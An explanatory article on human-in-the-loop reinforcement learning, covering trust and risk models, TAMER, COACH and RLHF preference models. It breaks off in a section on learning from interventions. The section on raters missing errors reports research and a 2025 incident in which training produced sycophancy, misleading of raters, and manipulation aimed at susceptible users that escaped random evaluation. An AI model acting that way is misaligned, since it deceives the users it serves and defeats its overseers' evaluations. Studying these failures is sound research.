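# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning and models of human trust and risk perception

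## What it means to have a person in the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring higher scores. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person's feedback or actions affect what the system learns or does while it trains or works. For example, the person might rate a chatbot's answers, take the wheel from an automated car, or clear a table next to a robot arm. To learn from people or work beside them, the system needs a human model, which is a formula for how likely a person is to take each possible action. When the machine can do damage, the model usually has to account for how much the person trusts it and how risky the situation looks to them.

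In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) define the field much more broadly. They argue that all reinforcement learning has people in the loop, because people define the problem and the scoring before training, guide the system during it, judge whether the result is fit for use, and are then affected by it. This fairly describes how projects run, but it groups a program that learned a board game entirely by playing itself with a robot whose owner repeatedly grabs its arm, even though only the robot has to interpret a person's actions.

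### A robot, a person and a table

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) uses a task simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A robot arm and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. At each step, the robot starts moving towards one of the remaining objects, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes by picking up the object.

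The robot is the agent, the system that learns or plans. The state is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next, here the set of objects still on the table. Reaching for a particular object is an action. After each step the team receives a reward, and Chen and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
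| Robot drops the object | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sealed bottle on the floor does no harm, spilled fish does some, and broken glass does the most. It is better for the robot to succeed than for the person to intervene, because this saves the person effort.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. "Glass first, then the can, then the bottles" is a policy. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

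$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $\pi$ the policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process ends after each step, so the sum equals the expected undiscounted reward of that process.

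With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that never drops anything and a person who never intervenes, taking the glass first, then the can, then the bottles is worth $3 + 1.8 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 \approx 7.0$. Taking the bottles first and the glass last is worth about 6.1, so the robot should start with the glass. If the person would instead stop a robot that went straight for the glass, but would let it take the glass after watching four clean pick-ups, starting with the glass is worth only 4.0, while leaving it until last is still worth 6.1. The robot's best policy has changed, even though its ability and the objects have not, because it depends on the person's policy. That policy is unknown in advance, so Chen and colleagues have the robot maximise its value averaged over the human policies it might face.

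### What the person contributes

The table task comes with its rewards written down. In most homes nobody could write them down. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a household robot that arrives in a new home and has to learn where its owners stow things, which tools they use and which behaviour they can't stand. The robot has no access to the true reward function. It learns an estimate from the owners' feedback and then looks for a policy that scores well on the estimate. In this role the person is a source of information about the reward, and working out what they want from what they do or say goes by the name of reward inference. (Metz and colleagues add that a true reward function may not exist at all where people judge by taste and judge inconsistently. Most of the mathematics assumes that it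 does.)

A person can also act by accepting what the agent is doing or overriding it, and either choice changes what happens next. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, assumes that the robot does not know the reward and that an expert, who may make mistakes, can take over at any step. The robot records the state, its own action, the expert's action if there was one, and the state that followed. The expert decides whether to step in without seeing the robot's next action, since nobody can realistically check every motion in advance. Not intervening therefore reflects what the expert expects the robot to do. In the table task, Chen and colleagues let the person see which object the robot is reaching for, so not intervening is a judgement on that particular move.

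Finally, the person is part of the environment and has a hidden state. How much they trust the robot and what they think could go wrong both affect what they will do, but cameras can't record either. Metz and colleagues also include the person's knowledge and exhaustion in this state.

A single takeover usually involves all of this at once. Someone who snatches the glass shows that breakage matters to them, changes the outcome, and probably reveals some distrust. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an existing robot-learning system, Sirius, that uses takeovers both as corrections to imitate and as evidence of trust. It is hard to decide how much to treat a takeover as one or the other. If the person took the glass because they doubted the robot, and the robot treats the takeover purely as a correction, it will learn to change a grip that was fine.

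### Planning when part of the state is hidden

In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees the full state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent cannot observe a person's trust directly, so a problem whose state includes trust does not meet the first condition. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not fully reveal it.

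Since the agent cannot condition its actions on a state it does not see, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state the world might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it replaces the old belief $b$ with a new one by Bayes' rule, which Kaelbling and colleagues write as

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. The agent first predicts where the world has probably moved, then gives more weight to the states in which its latest observation would have been likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting belief contains everything in the agent's history that is useful for deciding what to do next, so the agent doesn't need to keep the history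 itself.

Their worked example has two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. Listening points to the correct side with probability 0.85. An agent that starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left computes

$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

With a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so it is better to listen again, which has a reward of −1. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the door to about 6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best long-run plan is to keep listening until one side is two growls ahead. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five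 growls.

A POMDP doesn't separate actions that gather information from other actions. When a robot reaches for the can to clear it, the robot also learns whether the person will let it. In the trust-POMDP that Chen and colleagues use for their table, the person's trust is the hidden state, like the tiger's location, and the person's interventions are observations, like the growls.

### Trust and reliance

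To define the trust that the robot is estimating, much of this literature starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust matters little where nothing can go wrong, so one would expect even a wary person to let the robot pick up a sealed bottle.

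Reliance is the observable act of letting the agent proceed or following its advice. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to the behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so is not worth the effort. People may also rely on a machine without trusting it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, point out that an onlooker may credit a person with trust when the person simply felt they had no other option.

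Some researchers define trust differently. Wagner and colleagues call it a belief, and a recent review by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a willingness to accept and rely on a system's suggestions. Lee and See have a good reason not to define trust as reliance or the intention to rely. Workload and a person's confidence in their own skill also change how often they rely on a machine, so anyone who uses that definition will mistake those changes for changes in trust. A learning algorithm is especially prone to this mistake because its data about the person are usually limited to behaviour.

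Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See describe the corresponding behaviour with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. One of Lee and See's examples of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Chen and colleagues also observed disuse when inexperienced participants stopped the robot from moving the wine glass, although it could handle every object on the table.

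### True risk and perceived risk

Those participants were being reasonable. Let $p$ be the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will clear the glass safely. Staying put then has an expected reward of $3p - 9(1-p) = 12p - 9$, against 0 for intervening, so it is the better choice only if $p$ is above 0.75. The threshold for the fish can is two thirds, and there is no threshold for a bottle. Someone who gives the robot a 60% chance of success on every object should therefore let it clear the bottles but intervene for the can and the glass.

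Wagner and colleagues compute risk as loss times probability, summed over the ways things can go wrong. The loss is the difference between the outcome if the trusted party does what it is trusted to do and the outcome if it does not, which for the glass is $3 - (-9) = 12$. If the robot drops one glass in fifty, the true risk of staying put is $12 \times 0.02 = 0.24$. A person who expects it to drop two in five perceives a risk of $12 \times 0.4 = 4.8$, twenty times as much. Wagner and colleagues argue that perceived risk, not true risk, drives the decision. They give the example of a trust fall, in which one player leans back and another catches them. Perceived risk rises if the catcher looks weak, if the faller was dropped last time, or if the ground is covered in nails rather than grass.

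So a robot can see people do the same thing for quite different reasons. A person who takes the glass may doubt the robot or may just value the glass highly. Trust in the robot mainly affects how probable the person thinks a failure is, while the situation mainly affects the loss if the robot fails.

### The noisy-rational model

People also slip. A person who ought to stay put by their own estimate will sometimes intervene, out of haste or inattention, and a model that gave such an act zero probability would break down the first time it happened. The usual remedy is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, write it as

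$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\theta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\theta R(a'))}$$

$R(a)$ is the person's expected reward from action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions available to them. The rationality coefficient is $\theta \ge 0$, which many papers write as $\beta$. At $\theta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\theta$ grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit always does. When actions have long-run consequences, the value of taking $a$ now and continuing from there replaces $R(a)$.

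With two options only the gap between their rewards matters, because the odds in favour of the better one are $\exp(\theta \times \text{gap})$. The probability that a person chooses the better option comes out as:

| $\theta$ | Rewards 2 and 1 | Rewards 2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% |

Mistakes are common when the options have nearly equal rewards and rare when the rewards differ greatly, which is plausible as a first approximation. The table also shows that $\theta$ has meaning only relative to the unit of reward, since doubling every reward and halving $\theta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. This is one way to see why, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, nobody can estimate $\theta$ from choices unless some reward function is known in advance.

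*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a justification for using exponentials. If all we know about a person is that their choices earn an average reward within some margin of the best possible, many probability distributions could describe those choices. The one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, adds no further assumption about the person, and it has the formula above. The wider the margin, the smaller the coefficient.

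That argument supports the formula as a default for someone who knows nothing else about the person, but often one does know more. Kwon and colleagues mention that people offered a choice between a certain 100 dollars and an 80% chance of 130 dollars tend to take the certain money, although the gamble is worth 104 dollars on average. No value of $\theta$ reproduces this, since the formula always gives the option with the higher expected reward at least an even chance of being chosen. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more than gains, can reproduce it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cautions that the formula is not a model of learning either, which matters when the person is still finding out what the robot can do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes replacing it with models of the reasons people act on.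 The formula is still the standard choice, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers still usually treat the coefficient as one fixed number.

### Why behaviour needs a model

The robot at the table might start out believing that a person is equally likely to be trusting, giving it a 90% chance of success on any object, or doubtful, giving it 60%. It reaches for the glass and the person stays put. By the earlier formula, staying put is worth $+1.8$ to the trusting person and $-1.8$ to the doubtful one. With $\theta = 1$, the noisy-rational model gives them probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14 of staying put, and Bayes' rule moves the robot's belief that the person is trusting from 0.5 to 0.86. With $\theta = 5$, the same observation moves it to 0.9999. With $\theta = 0$, it stays at 0.5 because the person acts at random. If the object had been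 a bottle, the belief would have risen only to 0.52 with $\theta = 1$, since both kinds of person would probably have stayed put.

The person did the same thing each time, but how much the robot could conclude from it ranged from nothing to near certainty. Behaviour is evidence of a person's goals, trust or perceived risk only if we assume something about how these produce behaviour. Every method that learns from people or plans around them therefore needs a human model, though in some methods this model is implicit. Counting every takeover as a mistake by the robot, for example, means assuming that the person never steps in without cause.

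## Learning from ratings and comparisons

The simplest way to teach an agent is to watch it and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats this evaluative feedback as reward can learn the wrong behaviour, because it tries to maximise the total. If a trainer praises each step that a robot takes towards a door and doesn't scold the steps back, the robot earns the most reward by pacing back and forth without ever arriving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier work often ran into such loops. To avoid them, an algorithm needs a better model of what the trainer means by a key press.

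### Ratings as values to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that the trainer has already thought about where an action leads. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly knows that it will cause trouble later, and scolds at once. If the signal already covers the long-run consequences, the agent has no need to add up future signals. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's signal for action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. After a signal $h$, the simplest version of the update is

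$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest signal. If the trainer presses nothing, the estimate stays where it is, because a silent trainer may be content or may have stopped paying attention. TAMER also gets by without random exploration. When the trainer scolds an action often enough, its predicted signal drops below that of some alternative, and the agent tries the alternative.

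TAMER sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later variant, VI-TAMER, that sets $\gamma$ close to 1 and plans for the largest accumulated human signal.

When the agent acts quickly, it's hard to tell which action a trainer's signal refers to. In Tetris the agent makes less than one move per second, so it's clear which move a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone therefore divide each signal among recent actions according to the chance that the trainer was reacting to each one. For Mountain Car they assume the delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and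 the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained Tetris agents with TAMER by rating their play, and by the third game of their third attempt the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. At that point, none of the established learning methods in the comparison had cleared more than five. The best of those methods eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Ratings produced a decent player quickly, which is valuable when every mistake costs money, but they didn't produce an excellent one.

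### Ratings as comments on the current policy

TAMER works best if the same action in the same state gets about the same feedback throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that the feedback would change, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and +50 (generous reward).

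The dog was following a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest. On average, participants gave the first step of this route 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. The first group differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. So people praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

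MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage function, which compares an action with what the agent usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's value from state $s$. Suppose the dog can choose between routes worth 0, 5 and 10. The advantage of the middle route is +5 if the dog habitually takes the worst route, −5 if it habitually takes the best, and 0 if it habitually takes the middle one, in which case the trainer has no reason to comment. The experiment fits this only roughly. In the group whose dog had been passable all along, the dog kept doing what it had done before, so a trainer who followed the advantage exactly would have left the slider in the middle.

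COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. It has no table of predicted signals. Each signal $f$ directly changes the parameters $\theta$ of the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

COACH makes an action more likely after a positive signal from a person and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the size of the signal. Many standard algorithms use the same update, but with an advantage estimate computed by the machine instead of the person's signal.

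The difference matters most when praise tapers off, as it naturally does once a pupil has learned something. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to train a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single small reward, it drove off. The small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. For example, if the estimate was 10 for staying and 5 for driving, a reward of 1 would pull the 10 down, and the robot would move once it fell below 5. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive signal strengthens the behaviour.

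COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew what each algorithm did with a reward, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. The proof that COACH converges to a locally best policy assumes that the trainer's signals equal the advantage (or $Q^\pi$). Both depend on the agent's policy, which a person can only guess at by watching the agent. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for a variant of the algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to larger problems, trainers could give only −1, 0 or 1, so their signals showed the direction of an improvement but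 not its size. The assumed reaction time also had to increase from 0.2 seconds in the original study to just over a second.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Someone has to watch a TAMER or COACH agent for as long as it is learning, which isn't feasible if the agent needs thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found a way to support much more training with a few hours of human judgement, and much of today's practice derives from their method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces preference-based reinforcement learning back to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011.

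An agent starts by acting more or less at random in its environment. Software cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from recordings of its behavior and shows them side by side to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls the two clips equal, or says they can't compare them. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons were more consistent.

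The answers then go into fitting a reward model, a neural network $\hat r$ that gives a number for each step. To connect the numbers to the answers, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It is the noisy-rational formula with two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, as the options:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

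The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make people's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\ln \hat P$ over those answers. If the model gives two clips totals of 3 and 2, it predicts that the person will pick the first with probability 0.73. Picking the first adds 0.31 to the loss. Picking the second adds 1.31, and training then moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order.

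The formula implies that people almost never get an easy comparison wrong, but tired people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability of either answer between 5% and 95%.

Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The agent can practise against the reward model for any length of time without anyone watching. Meanwhile, people compare clips of its newer behaviour, which keeps improving the reward model. The software trains several reward models and shows people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

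With 700 human comparisons, agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agents learned substantially on most of them, but on Q*bert they never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback did better than the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers themselves also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. (The curves for real human feedback on the robotics tasks each come from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.)

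The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the policy soon reached situations the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

This recipe became standard for language models. Metz and colleagues observe that people now often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from pairwise preferences, although they consider pairwise comparison a very limited way to communicate. A rater sees a prompt and two or more replies and chooses between them, so the "clip" is usually a whole reply. The usual training objective also contains a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with:

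$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Some newer methods use this relation to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still assume a model of how people choose.

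It is unclear how much a comparison reveals about a rater's real preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) review findings that raters change their answers, sometimes against their own judgement, when they believe a system will learn from them, and that raters differ in how they interpret principles such as helpfulness and honesty. They therefore suggest treating comparisons as survey answers, which depend on how the question is asked.

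### Summed reward or regret

The Bradley-Terry formula requires an assumption about what people compare. Christiano and colleagues, like most who followed them, assume that people compare the sum of rewards within each clip, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people compare how good the decisions were. In one of their example clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash, while most people would presumably favour the other.

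Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, the amount that the decisions in a clip lose compared with the best course:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The stars mean that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and any mistake raises it. The preference probability comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's summed reward replaced by its negative regret. COACH uses a similar idea but compares decisions with the agent's current policy instead of the best possible one.

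The two readings conflict in a small example. A delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin it picks up, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is four moves away. In clip A, the van drives two moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on each. In clip B, it drives two moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

| | Clip A (coins) | Clip B (towards goal) |
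|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best total still to come | 44 | 48 |
| Total with the best finish | 44 | 46 |
| Regret (best possible total is 46) | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 12% | 88% |

If a person prefers B and the algorithm assumes that preferences depend on partial return, it will conclude that the person dislikes coins or likes the road to the destination.

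To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game of this sort, with rewards in dollars, and had them compare clips. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Partial return predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.62 and regret with 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means that partial return gave a typical answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Regret therefore describes people better, but both models leave most of what people did unexplained.

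The effect on the resulting policies depended on the amount of data. When Knox and colleagues split the answers into small batches of roughly 20 to 90, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With a few hundred answers or more, both models produced nearly optimal policies, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return model's performance. Without that batch, its policies did worse than acting at random.

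Another argument doesn't depend on how people actually answer. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons from someone who follows one of the models perfectly, answers based on regret always determine which policies are best, while answers based on partial return may not. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit. Adding 2 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no preference changes. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to leave. A task of fixed length doesn't have this problem, which may be one reason so many experiments, including those of Christiano and colleagues, use fixed-length episodes.

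Gambles cause a different problem. Suppose a safe action gives 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win some other amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges clips by their outcomes and never makes mistakes gives the same ranking in both cases, with the winning clip first, the safe one second and the losing one last. Someone who judges by regret ranks both risky clips above the safe one if the win is 11 and below it if the win is 9, so their answers show which action they want the agent to take. Mistakes help with this problem, because how often people make them shows how close in value the options are.

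*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case in which people answer by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage $Q^* - V^*$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest, and treats it as reward. Maximising the exact advantage would still lead to the best actions. But as in the maze, comparisons don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. If the fitted values are all a little too high, every additional step adds reward, and the agent can increase its total by taking longer than necessary.

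Regret is hard to compute because the algorithm needs the best policy for every reward function it considers while fitting, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate. The model also assumes that people recognise the best course when they see it, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder. For a language model that gives a single reply, the choice between the two models hardly matters, because they are equivalent when both options start from the same prompt and end the task. The choice would matter for an assistant that works through a task in many steps.

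### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

When a preference model doesn't match how people compare clips, one can also try to change how they compare them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the reward function the same and tried to change how people used it to make these comparisons. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, which brought people's answers close to whichever model they were targeting. This method requires already knowing the reward function, in which case there is no need to collect preferences, but it shows how far people's answers can move under ideal conditions.

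The other two methods could work in practice. Training people beforehand to compare clips in a particular way also brought their answers close to the intended model. Changing only the wording of the question moved answers toward the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, trained participants applied what they had learned to a new task, and their answers no longer conformed at all to one of the models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this may have been too tiring. If so, such training would be less useful where raters move between many kinds of task.

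They also separate judging a clip by its outcome from judging it by the decisions made, which coincide when nothing is left to chance. Suppose a van takes a tunnel that might lead straight to its destination or into a fatal collision, and it arrives safely. A person who compares how much better off the van is at the end will prefer this clip, while a person who compares decisions will prefer one where the van took the road. Most people can probably see the point of both answers, so it seems sensible to tell raters which kind of comparison the algorithm is designed for. None of this helps if raters can't tell good behaviour from bad.

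### When raters miss the error

Suppose a question has a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one, and raters choose the correct answer only when they catch the error in the other, which happens 40% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model assigns it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ more reward than the correct one. Collecting more comparisons from these raters makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the ranking.

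The 10% allowance for careless answers doesn't fix this problem. If raters chose at random a tenth of the time and correctly otherwise, the right answer would still win 95% of comparisons. Random mistakes weaken a preference but don't reverse it, whereas a persuasive error pushes many raters in the same direction. In this example, the allowance makes things slightly worse because the model attributes some of the 40% of correct choices to carelessness, which increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.45.

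Policy optimisation magnifies the wrong answer's lead of 0.41 in reward. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by $\exp(0.41/\lambda)$, which is 1.5 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 58 with a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. In the second case, a model that at first gave the correct answer nine times as often as the wrong one would end up giving the wrong one about six times as often as the correct one. If training finds even more persuasive errors, which raters catch only 20% of the time, the lead rises to 1.39.

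Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that, in human preference data, a reply was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Training on these comparisons therefore rewards sycophancy, though they may not account for all of it.

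*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects raters' judgments. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. Training from human feedback made the models better at convincing participants, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Raters with more time or better tools for checking would presumably have caught more of the errors, and in the example above, the correct answer earns the higher reward once raters catch more than half of the errors. But giving raters more time is expensive, and the study limited participants' time because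 real raters' time is also limited.

Companies can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everybody else properly. This follows from the training objective, because a model can adapt its reply to each user, so manipulating the susceptible few does not worsen its ratings from the other 98%. An evaluator who samples conversations at random will therefore mostly see good behaviour.

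Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using other language models as judges to filter out harmful replies. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the remaining manipulation was subtler. A filter removes only what the judge detects, so the feedback still rewards whatever the judge misses, just as human feedback rewards whatever the raters miss. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it.

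Something similar happened in 2025 in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began to withdraw it because it had made the model conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good, so it went ahead. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it too measured whether people liked the replies.

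## Learning from interventions

Unlike ratings and comparisons, which people give after the robot has acted, an intervention changes the robot's behaviour as it happens. It leaves a record of when the person stepped in, what the robot was about to do and what the person did instead. Depending on what it assumes this record means, a learning method can copy the person's action as correct, treat the robot's preceding actions as mistakes, or infer only that the person preferred their own action to the robot's.

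### Copying the correction

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what a person would do in each state. If the data contain only demonstrations, small errors build up. A robot that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. After its first error, it may be in a state the demonstrator never reached, where it is likely to err again.

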